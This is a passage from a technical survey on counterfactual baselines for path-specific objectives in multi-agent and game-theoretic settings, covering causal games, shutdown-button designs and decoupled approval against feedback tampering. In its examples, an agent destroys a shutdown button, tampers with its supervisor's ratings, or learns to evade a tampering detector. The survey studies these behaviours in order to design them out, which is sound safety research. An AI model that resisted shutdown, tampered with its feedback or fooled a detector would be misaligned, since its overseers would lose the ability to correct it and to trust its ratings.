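Lucas thought people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they and the forecaster understand it in the same way. If a government changes course in a series of unexplained steps, people find out gradually and react in ways that nobody can forecast. Policymakers who want to predict the response of citizens must therefore "take the latter into their confidence". This condition is awkward for a counterfactual baseline because the default policy is imaginary and nobody has heard of it, so the designer has to imagine the announcement as well as the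 policy. There may also be no data on how people respond to anything like it. Lucas thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess the American investment credit of 1962 accurately, because the policy was new and it was hard to tell what rule companies believed was behind it.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the critique applies most strongly when the agent's own policy helps generate the data, as it does for a recommender that learns from its users' clicks. In Cen and colleagues' music player model, a strategic listener gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, while a naive one responds to each song on its merits. If the algorithm ignores clicks, as a chronological feed does, the strategic listener has nothing to gain and behaves like the naive one. A readjusted baseline with a chronological default would therefore assume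 naive clicks, while a held-policy baseline would keep the strategic ones.

The experiment gives some support for this. Cen and colleagues told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study's purpose was to learn about people's tastes in music. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, including how long they listened.

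### Adding the choice of rule to the diagram

An ordinary causal influence diagram shows what an agent observes when it acts, but not what it took into account when it chose its rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable a mechanism node. A decision's mechanism node represents the agent's rule. The mechanism node of any other variable contains the probabilities or payoffs that govern it, which an agent may also consider when choosing its rule.

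In their job-market game between a worker and a firm, the firm's rule depends on the worker's rule, on how many workers are hard-working, and on the firm's own payoffs. Once the firm knows the worker's rule, it doesn't need to know the worker's payoffs. The worker's rule also depends on the firm's, so the arrows between the two rules form a loop, which an ordinary causal influence diagram does not allow.

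Each agent also has a rationality relation, which specifies the rules it might choose given what it considers. The relation can allow several rules, since an agent may be indifferent between them. The usual relation is best response. If each agent makes one decision, the combinations of rules in which every agent is best responding are the Nash equilibria. A designer who doubts that people optimise can use a looser relation, such as one that accepts any rule within a certain margin of the best.

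With these nodes in place, unannounced and announced changes are interventions at different points. For an unannounced change (a post-policy intervention), the designer sets the decision itself and leaves every rule unchanged. For an announced change (a pre-policy intervention), the designer sets the mechanism node, and the effect travels along the arrows to the other agents' rules. In practice, this means altering the game before solving it rather than after. To compute a readjusted baseline, the designer sets the scored agent's mechanism node to the default policy, solves for the other agents' rules, and works out what they do under those rules.

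A designer who has already observed the other agents must also choose how much of their observed behaviour to keep. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles. Under the simplicity principle, which they adopt for most of the paper, the designer recomputes every rule. Under the closest possible world principle, the designer keeps any rule that the change cannot affect. The simplicity principle can discard useful information. For example, a platform's advertisers may rethink their strategy when the feed changes, but its payment processor probably won't, so the designer can keep what they know about it.

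### What the announcement is worth in the job-market game

In the job-market game, half of all workers are hard-working, and the firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. The payoffs are as follows, with the worker's first and the firm's second.

| | Degree, hired | Degree, rejected | No degree, hired | No degree, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 4, 3 | −1, −1 | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
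| Lazy | 3, −2 | −2, 0 | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with chance m, hiring earns it 3m − 2(1 − m) on average and rejecting earns it −m, so it prefers to hire when m is above 1/3. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university. The firm hires applicants without degrees, since half of them are hard-working, and the worker gets 5. The firm's rule for graduates can be anything, because it never meets one.
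- Lazy workers stay away, and hard-working ones go with chance 1/2. The firm hires all graduates and hires other applicants with chance 4/5. Exactly a third of those without degrees are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent about them. The worker can expect 4.
- Everybody goes. The firm hires graduates, and it would hire anyone else with a chance of at most 3/5, which is low enough to keep even lazy workers at university. The worker can expect 3.5.

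Suppose that someone forces the worker to go to university without telling the firm. University lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, so if the firm's existing rule is to hire graduates with probability h, the worker's expected payoff is 5h − 1.5. In the equilibria where some or all workers already go, h is 1 and the expected payoff is 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, h could be 0, which gives −3/2. Hammond and colleagues report these two values, but anything between them is also possible, because that equilibrium does not determine h.

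They contrast this with the lottery that decides attendance by a coin toss. A firm that knows about the lottery in advance hires everyone, so the worker always gets the job, worth 5, and half the time pays the average cost of university:

5 − 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 5 − 3/4 = 17/4.

The lottery changes both the worker's behaviour and the firm's knowledge. To separate these two effects, the table below gives the worker's expected payoff, calculated from the same payoffs, for each kind of attendance with and without an announcement.

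| Rules in force beforehand | Forced attendance | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes, unannounced | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Some hard-working workers go, unannounced | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Everybody goes, unannounced | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Any of these, announced | 3.5 | 4.25 |

A held-policy baseline depends on which equilibrium the designer found the firm in. Where nobody goes to university, it also depends on how the firm would treat a graduate, which the designer can't learn by observing the firm. The announced values don't depend on either, because the worker's behaviour is fixed and the firm does best to hire every applicant it meets. If attendance is forced, the firm's rule for applicants without degrees is still undetermined, but the firm never meets one, so the rule doesn't affect the worker's payoff. The announced values are well defined here partly because only one agent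 has to readjust. When several agents have to readjust to each other, there may again be several equilibria, or none.

### When readjustment changes the agent's choice

These differences in value would not change what a worker scored on a path-specific objective chooses, because the worker's payoff is the sum of one term for the job and one for university. But a small change to the game makes the worker's choice depend on the baseline.

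Suppose a program decides whether the worker goes to university. Its designer wants it to count what the worker gains from a degree, but not the degree's value as a signal to employers, so the objective cuts the path from the degree to the firm's hiring decision. Under the default policy, nobody goes. At present everybody goes, and the firm hires only graduates. A degree makes the job worth 3 more to the worker, at no cost to the firm.

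Under a held-policy baseline, the firm keeps its rule and rejects everyone in the imagined world where nobody has a degree. The program then scores both options as if the worker will never get the job. University scores −1 or −2 and staying home scores 0, so the program keeps the worker at home, where the real firm rejects them. Under a readjusted baseline, the firm knows that nobody goes to university, so it hires everyone. University scores 7 for a hard-working worker and 6 for a lazy one, while staying home scores 5, so the program sends the worker to university.

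The readjusted baseline is closer to what this designer wanted to know. A firm that keeps demanding degrees when nobody has one is still treating the degree as a signal, so a held-policy baseline puts the signal back into the calculation. The worker also ends up with a job, but only by coincidence. The objective ignores the real firm's response, so the program would send the worker to university even if the real firm disliked graduates.

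### Who knows about the default policy

The example has one firm, which either knows about the default or doesn't. A real labour market would have some firms of each kind. Mishra and colleagues provide a way to handle this by letting each change to a game be visible to some agents and not to others. They prove that one can always arrange the changes in a sequence so that each agent sees the game as it stands after some number of steps. The sequence may undo an earlier change, so one agent can see a change that an agent later in the sequence does not.

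To find the outcome, the procedure solves the game as it stands and fixes the decision rules of the agents who will see no further changes. It then makes the next changes, solves the game again for the remaining agents, and repeats until no changes are left.

In the university example, suppose a share s of firms know about the default, and the worker applies to one firm at random. Firms that know hire everyone, and the others still hire only graduates. In the imagined world where nobody has a degree, the worker's chance of a job is therefore s, and going to university changes the program's score by 3s minus the cost. If fewer than a third of firms know, the program keeps every worker at home. If between one third and two thirds know, it sends only the hard-working ones, and if more than two thirds know, it sends them all.

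Agents' beliefs about each other's knowledge can also matter. Mishra and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each get a year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that person goes free and the other gets five years. Both therefore defect, for a total of four years. Now Alice alone learns that both will go free if both cooperate. She sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If Alice chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, and Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years, even though the only change made one outcome better.

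This result requires Alice to think that Bob has heard the news too. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect herself, and the total would stay at four years. So a designer who decides that some users know about a default policy must also decide whether those users think everyone else knows.

In this framework, an agent commits by fixing its rule before the game starts and revealing it to the other agents. Mishra and colleagues take the following game from earlier work, with the leader's payoff listed first and the follower's second.

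| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower plays L and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. A commitment to toss a fair coin between T and B gets 3.5. The best commitment is to play T with chance 2/3, which gets about 3.67, provided that the follower, who is then indifferent, plays R. All of this depends on the follower knowing. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L, and by these payoffs the leader gets 1. (The paper gives 2, which is the payoff without any commitment.)

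A publicly known default policy works like a public commitment, except that the scored agent doesn't have to keep it. Suppose the leader is the scored agent, the follower's move is the cut variable, and the default is B. A readjusted baseline sets the follower's move to R, since that is the follower's reply to a known commitment to B. The leader's score is then 4 for T and 3 for B, so it plays T and is scored as if the follower still expected B. But a real follower who expects T plays L, and the leader gets 2.

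The credit can lead to a worse decision if the leader has another option. Suppose the follower currently plays L, and the leader could take a guaranteed 2.5 instead of playing. The readjusted baseline scores T at 4, so the leader plays T and receives only 2. A held-policy baseline scores T at 2, so the leader takes the 2.5. Assuming that others know about the default can therefore make the scored agent too optimistic about cooperation it has done nothing to secure.

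### What it would take to build one

In a simulator, a designer could hold the scored agent to the default policy, retrain the other programs that are supposed to adapt to that policy, and leave the rest as they are. The designer would then run the default policy and use the behaviour of all the other programs, retrained or not, as the imputed values. These values don't depend on the action under evaluation, so the agent can't raise its score within an episode by influencing the others, although it may still be able to affect how they choose their rules.

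Retraining isn't possible when the other agents are people, so the designer needs a model of what they want. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) describes the standard approach. The analyst assumes that people are pursuing some goals as well as they can, infers those goals from their actions, and then solves for an equilibrium under the new rules of the game. Because the prediction depends on these assumptions, the paper proposes a method to measure how much the conclusion would change if they were somewhat wrong, and applies it to auctions, school choice and social choice. A designer could test a readjusted baseline in a similar way, by checking whether the scored agent's best action stays the same when people are less rational than the model assumes.

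*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) compares this kind of prediction with an easier one, which extrapolates the relation between circumstances and actions in the old game to the new one. This extrapolation resembles a held-policy baseline and does not require choosing among the new game's equilibria.

Nobody appears to have published a system trained on a path-specific objective with a readjusted baseline. Hammond and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues developed their tools to answer causal questions about games in general. Those tools make the baseline possible, but it is not yet an established approach. Common practice in multi-agent learning does not let the other agents readjust. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each agent's credit depends on how the team would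 have done if that agent had acted differently and all the others had taken the same actions. This is stricter than a held-policy baseline, which lets the others react, but it makes sense for dividing credit among teammates.

The closest recent work, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), deliberately uses the readjustment to bring a team to one particular equilibrium among several that complete the task equally well. Its method adds a module that steers a single agent's strategy towards an extra goal, and the other agents learn to coordinate with that agent. In one test, on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with many possible conventions, the extra goal was for the chosen agent to follow a convention that human players use. The team adopted the convention and did better at the game than when the agent received only a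 reward for following it. Steering every agent at once achieved similar results on the main task but often failed to reach the extra goal.

These experiments are about how one agent's policy influences the others' rules, an influence that a path-specific objective is meant to exclude. But they show that, in small games, researchers can change one agent's strategy and train the others to respond, which is the main computation that a readjusted baseline needs. Liu and colleagues assume that their diagram of who influences whom is complete or can be modelled precisely, and they acknowledge that this is hard in realistic settings. A designer would face the same difficulty with a readjusted baseline, and would also have to work out what each other agent knows.

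## Using the agent's own current policy as the baseline

A readjusted baseline requires the designer to imagine how people would respond to a policy that nobody has followed. An own-policy baseline avoids this by taking the scored agent's current policy as the default. The other agents already respond to that policy, so the designer can observe what they do. However, this makes the objective circular, because the agent chooses its policy by a score whose baseline depends on that policy.

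### A choice that is best against its own effects

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, turned this circle into a formal condition, working from an idea of Chris Olah's. Let d be a distribution over actions, meaning the chance with which the agent takes each one. Let B be the cut variable, C the outcome and U the reward. The score of any candidate distribution d′ is

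v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where ā ∼ d, a ∼ d′, B ∼ P(B | do(ā)) and C ∼ P(C | do(a), do(B)).

The agent in effect draws two actions independently. The first, ā, determines only the cut variable, and the second, a, determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal if d′ = d maximises v_d(d′), meaning that no other choice of d′ scores higher while the cut variable keeps the distribution that d gives it.

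Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button, which a person presses if the agent makes ten paperclips. The agent is rewarded for each paperclip if the button is unpressed and for shutting down if it is pressed.

| Action | Button afterwards | Reward if unpressed | Reward if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
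| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed by the person | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets a reward of 9. If we cut the path through the button and let p be the imputed chance that it is pressed, shutting down scores 10p and pressing the button first scores 5p. Making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p) and destroying the button first scores 9(1 − p). Interfering with the button is therefore never the best action.

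However, no single action is stable. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so p is 0 and making paperclips would score 10. If it always makes paperclips, the person always presses the button, so p is 1 and shutting down would score 10. The two actions score the same only when p is 1/2, which requires the agent to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. This mixture is the only solution, and it scores 5.

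Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a solution exists whenever the agent has finitely many actions. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a subset of that set. If every subset is non-empty and convex, and the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own subset. Here the points are distributions over actions, and the rule assigns to each d the distributions that score best against it. At least one distribution always scores best, and any mixture of two best distributions is also best, so each subset is non-empty and convex. Because v_d(d′) changes continuously with d, a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit, so the graph is closed. In the shutdown game, the best chance of making paperclips is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above it. When p is 1/2, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally good, including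 1/2 itself, so p = 1/2 is the solution.

The score of 5 is an average over pairings of an action with a button state. The only pairings that earn a reward are shutting down with the button pressed and making paperclips with the button unpressed, which earn 10 each. Neither can happen, so the agent's actual reward is always 0.

A designer who wanted the person's decision left alone gets only part of what they wanted. The agent never touches the button, but its coin toss determines whether the person presses it, and the odds of that toss depend on the agent's rewards, not on the person's judgement. If each paperclip were worth 3 instead of 1, making ten would score 30(1 − p), and the person would press the button three times in four.

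The designer also has to hold d fixed while the agent compares alternatives. If the agent could choose d to maximise v_d(d), it would count the effect of its own policy on the baseline. Always destroying the button would then score 9, compared with 5 for the even mixture, and the control incentive would return.

Taylor also considers a ten-step version. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button, or destroy it. The person presses the button once there are eight paperclips, and the agent can see the press. The reward is the number of paperclips if nobody presses, and otherwise the number of steps the agent spends shut down. Taylor's post proposes stopping after seven or eight paperclips with equal chance, which scores 5. This policy is not stable, because against an even chance of a press at step 8, making paperclips until the press comes scores 6, earning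 10 without a press and 2 with one.

In general, that policy scores 10 − 8p and shutting down immediately scores 10p. These are equal when p is 5/9, so the agent starts making paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately. It scores about 5.6 and actually earns about 1.1, but it does stop when the person presses the button.

### Armstrong's alternative

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested a way to avoid the circularity. The ordinary expected reward of an action a weights each value b of the cut variable by P(b | a). Armstrong replaces this with P(b), which makes the variable artificially independent of the action. P(b) still depends on a distribution over actions, but the agent doesn't optimise that distribution. Taylor requires it to be the same as the one the agent optimises, while Armstrong leaves them separate,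 so his proposal is a policy baseline with an outside default.

In the shutdown game, a default of shutting down gives p = 0, so the agent makes paperclips and the person presses the button. A default of making paperclips gives p = 1, so the agent shuts down and the person doesn't press the button. The agent's choice is definite in both cases, but the imputed state of the button is wrong. If the default picks one of the four actions at random, p is 1/2, as in Taylor's solution. But the agent could then make paperclips every time, because that also scores 5. Taylor's condition rules this out, since p would rise to 1.

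Armstrong suspected that his version might behave oddly, because there may be no natural choice for the second distribution. One commenter on his post gave an example in which the default is to act at random, and people wouldn't press the button in response. The agent is then confident that nobody will press it, and doesn't check whether anybody has. A suggested fix is to use the agent's real past actions and randomise only the present one, so that the agent starts watching the button once it has done something to provoke a press. The reply was that an agent might then modify itself early, to lock in its present estimate before later evidence could change it.

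Another comment describes an exploit in which the agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If the button is unpressed, the agent must have won, and P(b) has already fixed the weight of that case. With a prize of 1,000 and a weight of 1/2, the ticket adds 500 to the score, whatever the odds of winning. The exploit works only if the designer conditions on the button's state, treating it as evidence about the lottery. Taylor's formula sets the state by intervention, so the state is not evidence of a win.

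### The case for using real behaviour

A designer with an own-policy baseline doesn't have to invent a default or decide who has heard of it. Re-estimating the other agents' rules also becomes less of a problem. In the corridor, an up-to-date estimate was wrong for a default of keeping right, because the other agent had got used to a scored agent that kept left. If keeping left is the default, the same estimate is correct. (Keeping right would be stable too, if both agents did it.)

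The nested counterfactual can actually occur. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so even on an aggressive day they respond to the car's general reputation, as an own-policy baseline assumes.

In the same example, the daily comparison may favour careful driving, but once other drivers learn that the car is always careful, they may start cutting it off. An own-policy baseline will include their new behaviour once the car's policy has changed, so the comparison never counts that behaviour as a disadvantage of the change.

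If the other agent reacts to the particular action, as the person with the button does, the response assigned to it matches its actual behaviour only on average. The person presses the button half the time, but never when the agent has just shut down. An agent about to make ten paperclips would still assume a 50% chance of a press, so it would accept a bet that pays 10 if the button stays unpressed and costs 9 otherwise, and would lose every time. A comment on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* makes this objection to a later design, which also treats the button as independent of what leads a person to press it. A reply defending the design accepts the problem but doesn't treat it as necessarily fatal, since agents that accept correction can be expected to be inefficient in some ways.

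### Decoupled approval

A training method already uses the agent's own policy in this way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study agents that learn from a supervisor's ratings and can tamper with those ratings. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, the query k. The rating then makes the query more or less likely in future:

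θ ← θ + α (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate and δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k in state s. The last quantity, c, is whatever the executed action has added to the rating by tampering. Because the agent drew a and k separately, c is independent of k. It therefore raises the probability of every query alike, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, these increases cancel on average.

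Suppose honest work earns an approval of 1, while tampering earns 0 but adds 5 to the next rating the agent reads. An agent that learns from ratings of the action it took sees 1 for work and 5 for tampering, so it tampers. With decoupling, the agent instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If its current policy tampers with probability q, the average rating it reads is 1 + 5q for work and 5q for tampering, so work rates 1 higher for any q.

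Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline, with the current policy as the default and the rating mechanism as the delicate state. Ordinary training also uses a delicate state produced by the current policy, but that state results from the same action being evaluated, so all the protection comes from the separate draw.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing the blocks. The table shows how often agents tampered after training and their average reward from apples.

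| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the switch to approval. Approval rates each action's overall merit, so the agent never plans ahead for a chance to tamper. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. Another agent, penalized by a trained tampering detector, learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes. The approval ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how people's ratings would respond. People may also find it harder to rate actions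 that the agent hasn't taken.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, as it would if the user became more generous about everything. The assumption fails if the user comes to like the particular thing the agent did, which Uesato and colleagues call the problem of self-aggrandizing actions. If tampering adds 5 only to ratings of tampering, queries about work return 1 and queries about tampering return 5q. Tampering then scores higher than work once the agent already tampers more than a fifth of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough at each step, which is consistent with this example, but they leave a general proof to future work.

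### Whether training settles down

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the standard proofs of convergence apply only if the imputed value does not depend on the current policy. Those proofs assume that the agent faces a fixed problem. An own-policy baseline breaks this condition, because each update to the policy changes the imputed response and therefore the rewards for the next update. The agent still can't gain by influencing the delicate state with the action under evaluation, but the designer loses the usual assurance that training will converge.

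Decoupled approval avoids the circularity problem because its proof assumes that the rating is a sum, so the baseline can't change which action is best. The circularity does matter in the shutdown game, which lacks this additive structure.

Bell and colleagues analyse learners whose rewards depend on their own policy. They prove that agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a policy where every action they might take is best given that policy, which is Taylor's condition in another setting. One of their examples is an old puzzle in which Death predicts your policy and goes to the city where he expects to find you. Staying in Damascus is worth 10 times your chance of fleeing to Aleppo, and fleeing is worth 10 times your chance of staying. The shutdown game has the same scores, with "shut down" and "make paperclips" in place of the two cities.

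The only stable policy is again an even mixture. Epsilon-greedy agents, a common kind of learner, can never reach it because they take the action they currently rate highest, apart from occasional random exploration. In the shutdown game, such an agent would make paperclips until it learned to expect a press, then shut down until it learned not to expect one. The deployed policy would therefore depend on when training stopped. Softmax agents, which choose higher-rated actions with higher probability, can mix more evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even they fail to settle on a stable policy.

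Prediction models have a similar difficulty when people respond to the predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then produces predictions that alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The paper proves that retraining converges if people respond only weakly to changes in the model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved.

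In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop the assumption about people by letting the designer choose models at random. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the designer saves every model such an algorithm produces and deploys one at random each time, no single replacement would do appreciably better on the resulting data. This result is close to Taylor's condition, but Farina and Perdomo score each model on the data that the same model produced, while Taylor scores each action against a response to a separate draw. A designer could use the technique for an own-policy baseline, but would need a new proof that the average policy meets Taylor's condition.

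## Whether the counterfactual has a single answer that can be computed

A recorded-state baseline always has one value, because the designer reads it from a record. The other baselines depend on how someone would respond to a policy, and game theory may allow many responses or none. Even when it allows only one response, experiments may not be able to reveal it. Taylor's fixed-point condition can also have several solutions, as it does in the two-lane corridor.

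### Responses that nobody has observed

In the job-market game, suppose the default action is to skip university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, so the worker's expected payoff under the default is 5q, where q is the chance that the firm hires an applicant without a degree. A held-policy baseline takes q from the firm's existing rule, and that rule differs between the three equilibria that Hammond and colleagues list.

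| What workers do now | What fixes q | q | Worker's default value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | Half of those without degrees are hard-working, so hiring them pays | 1 | 5 |
| Some hard-working workers go | They must be indifferent between 5q and the 4 they get with a degree | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody goes | Lazy workers must not prefer 5q to the 3 they get with a degree | 0 to 3/5 | 0 to 3 |

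In the last row, the upper limit on q comes from the workers. The firm never meets an applicant without a degree, so its plan for one doesn't affect its payoff, and any q from 0 to 1 is rational for it. Game theorists call such a situation "off the path of play". A designer usually picks a default policy because it differs from what the agent does now, so the counterfactual is likely to involve such situations.

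The gap can determine what the scored agent does. In the last version of this game, a program chose whether to send the worker to university, and a degree made the job worth 3 more. A hired graduate then gets at least 6, while skipping university brings at most 5. Everybody therefore goes, even if the firm would hire every applicant without a degree, so q, the chance that it would hire such an applicant, can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Here q takes the place of the share of informed firms, so the program sends hard-working workers if q is above 1/3 and lazy ones if q is above 2/3. For three firms that behave identically today but have q equal to 0, 1/2 and 1, the program sends nobody, only the hard-working, and everybody, respectively.

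Hammond and colleagues extend to causal games two of the methods game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria. Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that can be solved separately, but the job-market game tree has no such smaller part, so this requirement rules out none of its equilibria. Trembling-hand perfection requires each player's strategy to remain optimal under some pattern of very rare mistakes. Suppose workers occasionally skip university by accident. If both types slip equally often, half of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, and the firm should hire them all. If lazy workers slip more than twice as often as hard-working ones, fewer than a third are hard-working, and the firm should reject them all. Hiring and rejecting these applicants therefore both pass the test, and the designer would still need to know how often each type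 slips to choose between them.

A readjusted baseline avoids this problem here. If the firm knows that nobody goes to university, it meets only applicants without degrees. Its payoff from hiring them all is 6p − 2 higher than from rejecting them all, where p is the share of workers who are hard-working, so it hires them when p is above 1/3. In the original game p is 1/2, so the firm hires everyone and the worker's default value is 5, whichever equilibrium was in force before.

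But that value jumps from 0 at p = 0.32 to 5 at p = 0.34, and at exactly 1/3 it could be anything in between. The choice makes little difference to the firm, since at p = 0.34 hiring is better by only 0.04. A designer whose estimate of p is 0.35, give or take 0.03, can't tell whether to impute a job for everyone or for no one. The problem is worse if the firm is satisfied with any rule within 0.1 of the best, as Hammond and colleagues' looser models of rationality allow, because both rules are then acceptable whenever p is between about 0.317 and 0.35.

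### When several agents readjust to each other

Once the default policy is fixed, a single other agent faces an ordinary decision problem. It usually has one best response, because a tie requires two options to have exactly equal payoffs. Two or more other agents must also respond to each other, so they play a game among themselves.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day, with the same payoffs as in the corridor: 1 for passing safely and −10 for a collision. A delivery robot uses the same road, and its designer doesn't want it to influence which side people drive on. The default is that the robot stays in its depot. The drivers then have three equilibria: both keep right, both keep left, or each picks a side by tossing a fair coin. Tossing coins gives each driver an expected payoff of −4.5, but neither can do better while the other keeps tossing.

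The robot gets the same payoffs as the drivers if it leaves the depot, and 0 if it stays. It should keep right under the first equilibrium, keep left under the second and stay in the depot under the third. So each of its options is best under some rational response to the same default. Ten such pairs of drivers on separate roads would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equilibria.

Some games have no equilibrium of the kind the designer is looking for. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game if agents can use mixed policies, in which an agent draws a complete plan at random before play starts. But causal games normally use behavioural policies, in which an agent randomises separately at each decision, and Hammond and colleagues show that these games may have no equilibrium in such policies.

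Here is a small example. A company has two offices that can't communicate, and each chooses the north or south market. A rival chooses one market too. The company wins if both offices pick the same market and the rival picks the other, and otherwise the rival wins. Let a and b be the chances that the two offices choose north, and s the chance that the rival chooses south. The company wins with probability

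s·ab + (1 − s)(1 − a)(1 − b).

For any s, the company does best by sending both offices to the same market with certainty, since separate coin tosses would sometimes split them up. But the rival then goes to that market, and the company wants to switch, so no set of behavioural policies is stable. If the company could toss one coin each morning and tell both offices the result, the game would have an equilibrium in which the company wins half the time.

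An equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if every agent has perfect recall, meaning it remembers its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. Hammond and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, which is that the rules for an agent's own decisions don't depend on each other in a circle. The two offices fail this condition because each one's best rule depends on the other's. A program that runs as several copies without shared memory could fail it too. The designer would then have to find out whether the copies can coordinate their random choices before imputing an equilibrium, because one might not exist if they can't.

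### Carrying today's play into the imagined world

If the two drivers have kept right for years, they would surely still keep right if the robot stayed in its depot. Whether a formal counterfactual can use this knowledge depends on the rule that links actual play to imagined play.

To compute a counterfactual in a game, Hammond and colleagues first take each equilibrium consistent with the observations and update the probabilities of the noise terms. They then change the policy in question and solve for the agents' new rules. Finally, they calculate the outcome for every permitted pair of an actual equilibrium and an imagined one. When the change is unannounced, no agent chooses a new rule, so the two equilibria in each pair are the same. When it is announced, the designer has to decide which pairs to permit.

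The simplicity principle permits all of them, so it gives three answers for the drivers, even though they have kept right for years. Under the closest possible world principle, any rule that the change can't affect stays the same. If the drivers ignore the robot when they choose a side, they also keep right in the imagined world. But if they consider the robot, its policy helps cause their rules, and the designer may have to recompute those rules even though keeping right still suits everyone.

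A designer might prefer a stronger rule, under which each agent keeps its present policy as long as that policy is still a best response. The drivers would keep right in either case. The firm that hires only graduates would have to change its policy, because rejecting everyone would no longer be a best response, and the default value would be 5 as before. But if several agents' policies stop being best responses at once, the result under this rule can depend on which agent changes first.

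### What experiments can't reveal

Even if the other agents respond in a definite way, the designer still has to measure that response, and a path-specific score combines two imagined worlds. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which experiments are enough to determine such a score.

Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In their model, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can answer this because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researcher can cut the arrow from AZT to headaches.

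The same question about antibiotics has no experimental answer. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also affects whether the patient takes antibiotics. The calculation needs the pneumonia the patient has with AZT for the direct effect, and the pneumonia the same patient would have had without AZT for the antibiotics. No experiment shows both. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it "changes its story" from one path to another. There is a recanting witness if a permitted path runs from the action to some variable, and both a permitted and an excluded path run from that variable to the outcome. They prove that even a complete set of experiments can't determine the path-specific effect in that case. Without a recanting witness, experiments can determine it, provided that no hidden factor affects two variables at once. (Farquhar and colleagues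 print this criterion with a misplaced "no", which reverses it, but their conclusion is the right one.)

This problem usually doesn't arise for an agent that acts once, because the designer cuts only the arrow from the action to the delicate state. If the agent acts repeatedly, the next state of the environment normally affects both later rewards and the later delicate state. The designer permits the first effect and excludes the second, so the next state is a recanting witness. According to *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012), a group of variables linked by hidden common causes can create the same problem as a single witness.

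Avin and colleagues prove the result with two models that make the same predictions for every experiment. Their numbers can also describe a recommender. Suppose two thirds of users stay for a long visit when shown the default feed, and one third do when shown a new feed. The two populations below both match these figures.

| | Stay long under both feeds | Only under the default | Only under the new feed | Under neither |
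|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Population B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

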